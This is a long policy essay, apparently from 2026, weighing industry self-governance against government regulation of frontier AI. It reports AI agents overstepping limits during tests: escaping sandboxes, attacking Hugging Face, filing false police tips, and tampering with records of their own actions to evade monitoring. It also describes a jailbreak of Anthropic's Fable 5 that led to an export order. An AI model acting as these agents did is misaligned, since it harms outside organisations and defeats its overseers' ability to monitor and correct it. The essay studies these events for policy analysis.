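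Another report is relevant to the effects of competition. According to Görgen's summary of a *New York Times* article, OpenAI employees warned management months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Mascellino notes that by late September it had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Amodei considers such incidents less severe than the Hugging Face attack, but thinks every frontier developer should act as if that attack had happened to it.

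In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, a Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This significantly limits its testing, since some abilities are hard to test offline. By then government pressure was growing too. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that visa applications submitted by an Anthropic test model prompted the president's AI task force to take its first action.

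Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation.

Defenders of self-policing can find support in this record. A private company stopped the Hugging Face attack with its own tools, and OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual amount of access, which METR praised as a precedent. Both companies published embarrassing findings and tightened their procedures within weeks. A regulator might not have done better in May, when OpenAI's own staff had the evidence and the people in charge missed its importance.

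The record does not support the assumption that developers know what their systems are doing. Hugging Face and Transluce saw things that OpenAI had overlooked, which weakens the argument that decisions should be left to developers because they know more. If an intrusion is discovered only because its target has good security, there may be others that nobody has found.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people outside AI companies could detect a loss of control over AI systems. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts, including security engineers and specialists in open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It cites a British project that has collected hundreds of incidents from conversations with AI systems that users shared publicly. The paper concludes that outside monitoring is partly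 feasible and deserves funding from outside the industry, but that it cannot reliably detect a loss of control in real time. Many of the most revealing traces are in company records that outsiders cannot see.

### The White House Accord

The companies' main collective response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories were President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive attended the accompanying lunch, but Microsoft did not sign.

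Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should establish when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical harm. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
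3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

This structure is sensible and resembles how large firms supervise their financial accounts. If OpenAI had had all four layers in May, the team that noticed the agents' messages would have had somewhere to send its report. Amodei called the Accord "a start", according to Basu, while presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

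The Accord sets no penalty, enforcer or deadline. Trump called it morally binding. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that break it but did not specify them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but does not say who would sit on it. As Görgen points out, the auditors' reports go to the company's own directors, not to any public authority. Directors answer to shareholders, so the Accord does little about the externality.

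It is also unclear what "independent" means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't settle who is qualified to be an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main dangers, and still keep the same promise as a company that submitted to a thorough examination. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would profit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. The limits OpenAI placed on the METR and Redwood review show how much a review's value depends on its scope.

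Officials and the six companies met on December 3 and agreed on some deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. It will also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

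The pledges remain voluntary. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had assessed a model. Still, the companies went from a general promise to specific dates in just over two months. In January it will be easy to see which companies have hired an auditor, but judging the quality of those auditors will be much harder.

The companies are also trying to write common rules themselves. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents. The companies would have the technical knowledge to write good rules, but OpenAI's handling of the Australian case is a reason to involve somebody else as well.

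### Restraint that cost something

A company that delays a model gives up revenue and risks losing ground to competitors. A delay is therefore better evidence of caution than signing a pledge or setting up a committee, which involve less sacrifice.

OpenAI's pause in frontier training after the Hugging Face attack was costly, but the company was dealing with an emergency. It had just learned that its agents could get past its controls, and continuing at full speed would have risked another such incident, lawsuits and angry customers. The pause shows that a developer can stop when its own failure is public. It is weaker evidence of what a developer will do when a danger is still hypothetical.

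*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment work. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

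Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair from Anthropic's point of view. The benefit to everyone else is harder to judge, because the delay does not bind Anthropic's competitors, and one only a few months behind could reach the same capabilities soon after Anthropic would have.

Much therefore depends on how Anthropic uses the six weeks. If it prevents the theft of a dangerous model, or develops a better alignment method that others copy, the world could be safer even if rivals don't slow down.

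Anthropic has also opened itself to scrutiny by embedded evaluators. It promised them in September, and according to Amodei they had begun work by November. Under his plan, they check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. This goes well beyond the Accord, under which an auditor might see only what the company chooses to show. An evaluator with such access at OpenAI in May might have passed on the warning when employees' own reports had no effect.

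In February, Anthropic weakened its formal pledge to pause, and in November it chose to delay a model. That decision depended on Amodei's judgment and the company's strong market position, and the public has no assurance that either will last. Someone who trusts Anthropic's leaders may still think the decision to delay matters more than the pledge.

### The least careful company

Even if Anthropic keeps up its restraint, the public remains exposed to risks from other developers. As an invented example, suppose that four careful companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period and that a fifth has a 20 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 23 percent. It falls to about 22 percent if all four careful companies halve their risk, but to about 14 percent if only the fifth does. When one developer is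 much more dangerous than the rest, most of the possible reduction in risk would have to come from that developer, which is also the one with the weakest voluntary caution.

Developers differ widely in their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's grades run from B- to F on safety frameworks and from C+ to F on risk assessment. Anthropic, which got the best overall grade, and xAI, which got a failing one, both signed the Accord, so signing is weak evidence of how careful a company is. The grades are an imperfect guide too. OpenAI's C was among the three best, and the institute published it in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

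The danger also depends on what a company's models can do. A careless developer with a weak model may be less dangerous than a careful one with a very capable model. So a voluntary regime is roughly as safe as the least careful of the members whose models could do serious damage, and that group grows as capabilities spread.

Under a voluntary regime, nobody can order the least careful company to match the best. The only pressure on it comes from embarrassment and lost business, which Amodei's race to the top relies on. Public grades add to that pressure by showing which companies lag, but the results so far are mixed. Axios reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

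## Why governments might make the risk worse

Companies have left gaps in safety that a government could try to fill. Opponents of state action doubt that officials would fill them well. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials know less about frontier AI than developers and safety researchers do.
2. Officials' incentives favor organized interests and quick results over the long-term public good.
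3. Bad rules are hard to undo.
4. So state action is likely to leave existential risk unchanged or raise it.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if we also assume that state action would turn out no better than what developers would do if left alone. The standard in these premises is an ideal regulator, but the real alternative to government action is a handful of competing companies with faults of their own. Much of the dispute is about whether governments would do better than those companies.

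### What officials can know

Supporters of regulation accept much of the first premise. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei agrees that regulators often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. He associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek. For medicines developed with AI, he worries more that regulators will be slow than that they will miss dangers, since a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process. His case for AI rules therefore depends on the claim that the risks are now clear enough for officials to target, not on a general faith in regulators.

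Some people who work on AI safety think a government can enforce an alignment standard well only if experts already agree on what the standard is. If researchers had a proven method of alignment that cost no more than the alternatives, developers would use it anyway and a law would add little. If the proven method were expensive, developers would be tempted to skip it, and a law could do a lot of good by taxing or banning the shortcut. But if nobody has a proven method, officials can't tell safe systems from dangerous ones, so they must either ban everything or order precautions that look impressive but don't protect anyone. Alignment research has no proven method for superintelligence, so on this view a compromise written by frightened legislators would mostly hinder, in arbitrary ways, the people looking for one.

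This is a strong objection to a law that tells developers how to align a model, but a weaker objection to cruder rules. Judging whether a system is safe may be easier than building a safe one, and officials can be cautious, for instance by forbidding a type of system until somebody understands it. Many ordinary precautions need no theory of alignment. For example, an OpenAI team saw agents breaking the rules by exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A law could have required the team to stop the test and report what had happened, whatever experts thought about alignment.

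Governments can also hire experts, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute, or pay researchers to develop the missing standards. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from ITIF, a think tank wary of regulation, sorts 28 worries about AI by the remedy each needs. It puts superintelligence among those that need AI-specific policies other than regulation, such as research funding and support for industry standards, which amounts to an enabling role for government.

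### The incentives of officials

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, focuses on the second premise in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), an essay on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers write. He accepts that AI companies put the world at risk and that competition may push them to move too fast, but denies that this is enough to justify involving the government.

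Tabarrok's essay treats a government as thousands of people who mostly pursue their own interests. Nearly all the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders or after the next election, so Tabarrok expects officials to neglect it, much as they have neglected public debt and climate change. They do care about military competition. Governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, yet they built enormous arsenals while the civilian industry stagnated. Tabarrok fears that AI regulation would likewise slow the technology overall while its most dangerous uses advanced relative to the rest.

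At home, officials respond to well-organized groups. Tabarrok cites a 2023 Senate hearing on AI at which one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Officials may also misunderstand even a clear warning. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

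Tabarrok concludes that anyone who wants regulation must first give a reason to believe governments can reliably improve companies' incentives. A commenter on the essay replied that this standard is one-sided, because if governments neglect the risk by thinking only of the next election, there is no reason to trust companies that think only of the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that companies take the future into account better than politicians do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. For example, a farmer about to retire still looks after the soil because exhausted land would sell for less.

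The farmer example addresses short time horizons but not the externality. Buyers pay more for good soil, so a farmer who ruins it loses money when he sells. But investors don't discount an AI company's shares for the deaths a catastrophe would cause among people who own none. Tabarrok admitted in the same exchange that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways.

The military argument has a similar gap, because leaving private developers alone would not stop an army from using AI. Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, so a limit on commercial frontier models could slow military AI too, whether or not the government intended it.

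Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, made the best-known reply in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often misfires but think the world is in even greater danger without it. Surgery also goes wrong, but doctors still operate on patients who will probably die otherwise.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, distrusts this reasoning. If people who think disaster is almost certain are wrong, a drastic measure could ruin a future that would otherwise have gone well. Ngo sees a significant chance that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people would lead to totalitarianism, or hand alignment to governments that are worse at it than companies. The surgery comparison supports acting only if one thinks the patient is close to death and the surgeon is competent. Kokotajlo accordingly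 opposes a general call for more regulation and favors narrow duties for companies, above all to tell the public what their internal systems can do.

Another commenter, Seth Herd, pointed out that few officials understood existential risk in 2024, so nobody yet knew how they would respond to it. Officials also have children and grandchildren, which may give them a personal reason to take the risk seriously. Later events partly support this. Tabarrok wrote that no government would consider rules on misalignment, but in July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for assessing catastrophic risks, auditing developers and reporting incidents. Congress has not passed it, so Tabarrok's doubts about whether politicians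 will act remain reasonable.

### An environmental law that backfired

Tabarrok uses the American environmental movement of the 1970s as a best case for what AI safety campaigners could achieve. The movement won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The law restricts the government itself, so it shows that campaigners can overcome officials' ordinary incentives.

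Tabarrok argues that this success later undermined its own purpose, because reviews under NEPA now obstruct construction that would reduce carbon emissions. Oil and gas have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, and highways have exemptions that high-speed rail lacks. A large company such as Shell can afford the paperwork more easily than Terraform Industries, a clean-fuel startup. Many AI proposals would also make developers wait for a permit, and Tabarrok expects organized interests to distort them in the same way.

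The contrast between fuels is less sharp than this suggests. The oil and gas exemption covers certain small drilling projects, while large pipelines still go through review, and agencies have eased the reviews for some solar projects. More importantly, NEPA hurts the climate mainly by delaying new power plants while old ones keep burning fuel. But supporters of a permit for frontier AI may want delay. Even a slow and contentious licensing process would give safety researchers some extra time, though it would be a poor way to do so.

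The lesson about exemptions applies better to AI. A licensing law that exempted military projects or politically favored companies could stop careful developers while the most dangerous work continued.

NEPA also supports the third premise, since it has been in force for more than fifty years, but other rules have ended sooner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. So governments can undo a bad technology rule, but AI is moving fast enough that even a few years is a long time.

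### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens because a rule can be worth a fortune to one company while costing each citizen a few dollars, so the company hires lobbyists and the citizens do not notice. Regulators also depend on the industry for technical information, and many hope to work in it later.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. In 40 years, the board never approved a new major carrier. Congress took away its control of routes and fares in 1978 and later abolished the board.

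A company can benefit from a rule even when it has to pay to comply. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year (an invented figure) on audits, security staff and lawyers.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $40 million |
| Cost of compliance | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.04% | 50% |

The small developer probably closes. If 50 firms like it close, they give up $2 billion in annual sales. Suppose the large developer gains a quarter of that, or $500 million. At a 20 percent profit margin, it earns an extra $100 million, five times what the law costs it.

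David Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking this kind of advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's objection that the rules would not work at all for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks also compared a federal AI agency to the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. Sacks expects models to wait in long queues for testing while China moves ahead without the same limits.

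Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level. Exempting every firm with less than $500 million in revenue would reverse the result in the example above. The small developer would pay nothing, and the large one would pay $20 million without gaining any customers. The FRONTIER Act also sets different duties for developers of different sizes. Kahn adds that safety rules can be worth having even if they favor large firms somewhat. Restaurant chains probably comply with food regulations more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

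Whether an exemption works depends on where lawmakers draw the line and whether they keep updating it. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does tend to cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If training such a model costs $40 million now and the price of computing halves every two years, it will cost $5 million in six years. Lawmakers could raise the threshold over time or combine it with a revenue test.

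However, a higher threshold exempts more models that are dangerous. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach the same capability. They can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which doesn't add to the computing used in training. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and customize until few guardrails remain. A company of five people could fall below every threshold and still release a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. The case for exempting small firms is weaker for misuse than for loss of control, which is most likely to start with the most capable systems.

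The Washington Examiner column *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's financial interest in AI justifies some skepticism about his motives. That skepticism is reasonable, but his motives alone don't determine a rule's effects. A company can propose a good law out of self-interest, or sincerely propose one that ruins its competitors.

Sacks's charge is also mainly about competition. In the 2013 model of an AI race, fewer teams generally meant less danger, so a law that drove small developers out of business could lower existential risk while reducing competition. Capture raises existential risk more directly when companies persuade lawmakers to make the rules too weak. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei uses as his template, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

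Safety advocates saw this danger in the same Anthropic bill that Sacks thought too broad. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their complaint that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a license. Anthropic promised to revise the bill. The two criticisms can both be right, because a law can impose paperwork on many companies and still leave the government unable to stop the few with dangerous models.

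Kokotajlo's comments on Tabarrok's essay describe a similar outcome, in which a system of tests and safeguards restrains everyone except the large companies that most need restraint. He finds a simple pause appealing partly because a detailed scheme, though it may be better in theory, gives lobbyists more places to insert an exception.

### Effects on safety research

Safety researchers need to run models, look inside them and publish what they find. Governments could interfere with all three, though most of the harms people fear have not been observed so far.

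In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn notes that this helped prompt the British government to study how losing American frontier models would harm its economy and security. Researchers abroad presumably also lost access, and outside researchers cannot check a developer's safety claims about a model without running it.

A lasting restriction on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, would do more damage. Academics rely on these models because they can study the internals without a company's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, and might soon be deciding what AI research people may share. The United States has no general ban on them,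 so this remains a fear, but the encryption investigation is a precedent.

The White House has also kept the rulebook for its testing framework private, so outside researchers cannot examine the criteria or find mistakes in them. Classifying test results would be worse. If a developer discovered that its model had learned to deceive its monitors and officials kept the finding secret, researchers at other companies could waste months before finding the same problem.

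Licensing could unintentionally restrict safety research. Alignment researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave on purpose, to learn how the behavior arises and whether they can remove it. A rule against training dangerous models might forbid this. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Amodei's November plan would allow the government to block an internal training run as well as a release. Most academic experiments are far too small to fall under such a rule, but companies' safety work on full-sized models could need approval. A research exemption would solve this problem, but a company could describe almost any training run as research. No federal law in the United States yet requires such a license, so this too is a prediction.

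Critics also expect compliance work to absorb scarce talent. Few people know how to test whether a model is deceiving its overseers, and a company might have them fill in forms for an agency instead. This is plausible, but it rests on predictions of how companies would respond, not on data about how they have responded. A law could also have the opposite effect. A legal duty to monitor would have strengthened the position of the OpenAI employees who reportedly warned that monitoring was inadequate, and given the company a reason to hire more people like them.

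Governments sometimes hinder researchers by doing nothing. The federal government has still not created a safe harbor, which would protect researchers from legal trouble when they test a company's models in good faith. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose strict controls on developers, note that both sides of the debate support safe harbors.

### Telephones and the internet

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute argues that every revolution in communications technology has led to calls for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Thierer thinks central control of these technologies has endangered competition, innovation and free speech. In a market, many firms can try ideas and find out which ones work, whereas officials who control a technology have to choose winners in advance.

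The American telephone system fits this account. For decades, regulators protected AT&T's monopoly, and until 1968 federal rules let it forbid customers from attaching other firms' devices to its network. The internet developed under much lighter rules. Nobody needed a license to open a website, and in 1996 Congress shielded online services from most lawsuits over what their users posted. R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* presents American success in that era as a model for AI.

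The same history also contains regulation that helped. Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, finds it ironic that Washington was restricting two companies in 1956, the year of the workshop that gave AI its name. One restriction, an antitrust settlement, made AT&T license its existing patents to other companies for free, and economists have found that this increased innovation. The law also required phone companies to open their lines to early internet providers, which used them to reach customers. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws on the 1996 telecommunications law, which tried to create competition where established companies controlled facilities that their rivals needed. It recommends overseeing how AI's owners behave, since the technology changes too fast for detailed technical rules.

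In Thierer's history, rules that protected an incumbent or required permission to enter the market did harm, while rules that opened a network to competitors did good. This supports objecting to the first kind of rule, but not to government in general. The history provides little evidence about extinction risk either way, because telephone companies could not have caused human extinction.

### When trial and error may not be available

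In an earlier study that addresses extinction directly, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer defends permissionless innovation, under which people may develop a technology unless there is a specific reason to stop them. The alternative is the precautionary principle, under which they must wait until a regulator is satisfied. Thierer argues that precaution does harm that goes unnoticed, because nobody sees the products that never appear, and that it prevents people from learning through trial and error. He cites the claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear technology, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States. *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that calls to regulate speculative AI risks can look a lot like earlier calls to overregulate nuclear energy.

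But trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and correct it in time. Nuclear power met these conditions, since operators could learn from an accident at one plant and improve the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

Thierer replies that this doesn't make precaution the right default. Bostrom himself says that stopping technological development would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. Other countries would not agree to stop, and new technology is often the best protection against the dangers of old technology. But Bostrom proposes slowing only the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so showing that a complete halt is unworkable does not refute his proposal.

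Developers can still learn from smaller failures by trial and error. They learned from the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died, that their agents could tamper with their own records. If small failures are reliable warnings of large ones, permissionless innovation could reduce existential risk. But a capable system might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, leaving developers with no usable warning.

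In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett weighs lost innovation against the risk of extinction. About 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of 0.7 percent of the people now alive. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo guesses that a year's pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett, who puts the total risk not much above 10 percent, doubts that any measure could lower it that much, but finds it plausible that a pause could lower it by more than 0.7 points.

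On these numbers, lost innovation alone is a weak argument against a measure that reduces the chance of extinction even slightly. Opponents need to show that the measure would not reduce it, and that argument again depends on officials' ignorance and bad incentives.

Thierer also allows exceptions, accepting that some precautionary regulation may be necessary for autonomous weapons because everyone would agree that the danger is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. In 2023 Thierer considered superintelligence a far more open-ended problem. The incidents of 2026 have made loss of control more tangible, but developers contained all of them, so Thierer could still answer that the ordinary process of correction is working.

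## What governments have done and what came of it

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain have taken measures on frontier AI that range from asking for paperwork to forcing a company to withdraw two models. Their record is a rough test of both sides' predictions. Critics of state action expect officials to misjudge the technology, serve the wrong interests and leave bad rules in place, while supporters expect governments to secure precautions that competing companies would skip.

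### California's two bills

California's legislature passed the first major safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and later it would have needed an independent audit every year. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an agency's approval, but the state's attorney general could have sued those that judged it badly.

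OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got many of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't let officials stop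 a model, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 probably required little new work from developers, since most of the large ones had already published frameworks. It also restricts them less than it seems to. In late February, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. The law allows such changes as long as the developer publishes the new version of its framework and its reasons within 30 days.

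The agent incidents of 2026 show how the wording of such a law determines what it covers. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, does not count under that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception indicates a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions, so this second clause may apply, but that is open to dispute.

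SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting them. Developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request if its behavior raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced the attack a day after tracing it to its agents. It might have mattered in the Australian case, where OpenAI knew about the intrusion for weeks before telling the government.

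### Federal orders before June 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order gave officials no power to block a model, and when it was signed no publicly known model had used that much computing. Adam Conner writes in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order contained only two main groups of rules for AI and cloud companies, both small compared with what the Trump administration later assembled.

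President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Only his signature was needed, although critics of regulation warn that bad rules are hard to undo. Supporters of regulation worry that a good rule is just as easy to remove if it rests on an executive order.

Government testing continued after the revocation. In August 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on voluntary access to new models. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government thus kept its expertise after the legal duty ended, which is a point in favor of the enabling role.

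In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, and directing officials to withhold some federal funds from states with such laws. Maui Now quotes the White House's argument that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would weaken the United States in the global AI race. Senator Brian Schatz's office says he led six senators in introducing a bill to repeal the order.

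The executive order could not repeal state laws, so California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, the same month as the order. Developers still had to comply with these laws, and also had to guess how long they would last.

In May 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) described the administration as hands-off and resisting the government's usual urge to intervene. Five weeks later, the administration took the most drastic step any government has publicly taken against a frontier model.

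### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

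Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

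If those tests are right, the order took almost nothing away from attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others support it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, thought the response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

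The government first relaxed the controls on June 26, when it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

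Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to help test them, provide computing power for government research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. These commitments may be the most useful result of the episode, because officials who find a flaw before release don't need to withdraw the model afterward. But Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this cooperation would probably have come without the order.

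Users lost access to the models for nearly three weeks, including organizations that used Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, investors now had to consider that the government might turn off the company's products at any time.

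Officials' motives are also in dispute. The administration cited national security and feared that hostile users would bypass the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests instead that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked, because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Like Anthropic, the article says the state should be able to block unsafe models, but it calls this way of doing so arbitrary. The feud makes the suspicion about motives plausible, but nobody has published evidence that settles it.

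The legal basis was weak too, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce used a confidential letter, which can require a single company to get a license before exporting something. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, yet it barred all foreign nationals. Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, for example by handing over source code. A Fable user receives answers to questions but never sees the model's code or internal numbers.

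Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of ordinary software that customers run isn't an export, even though someone can reverse engineer the software from it. This weakens one argument Commerce could make in defense of the order, that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

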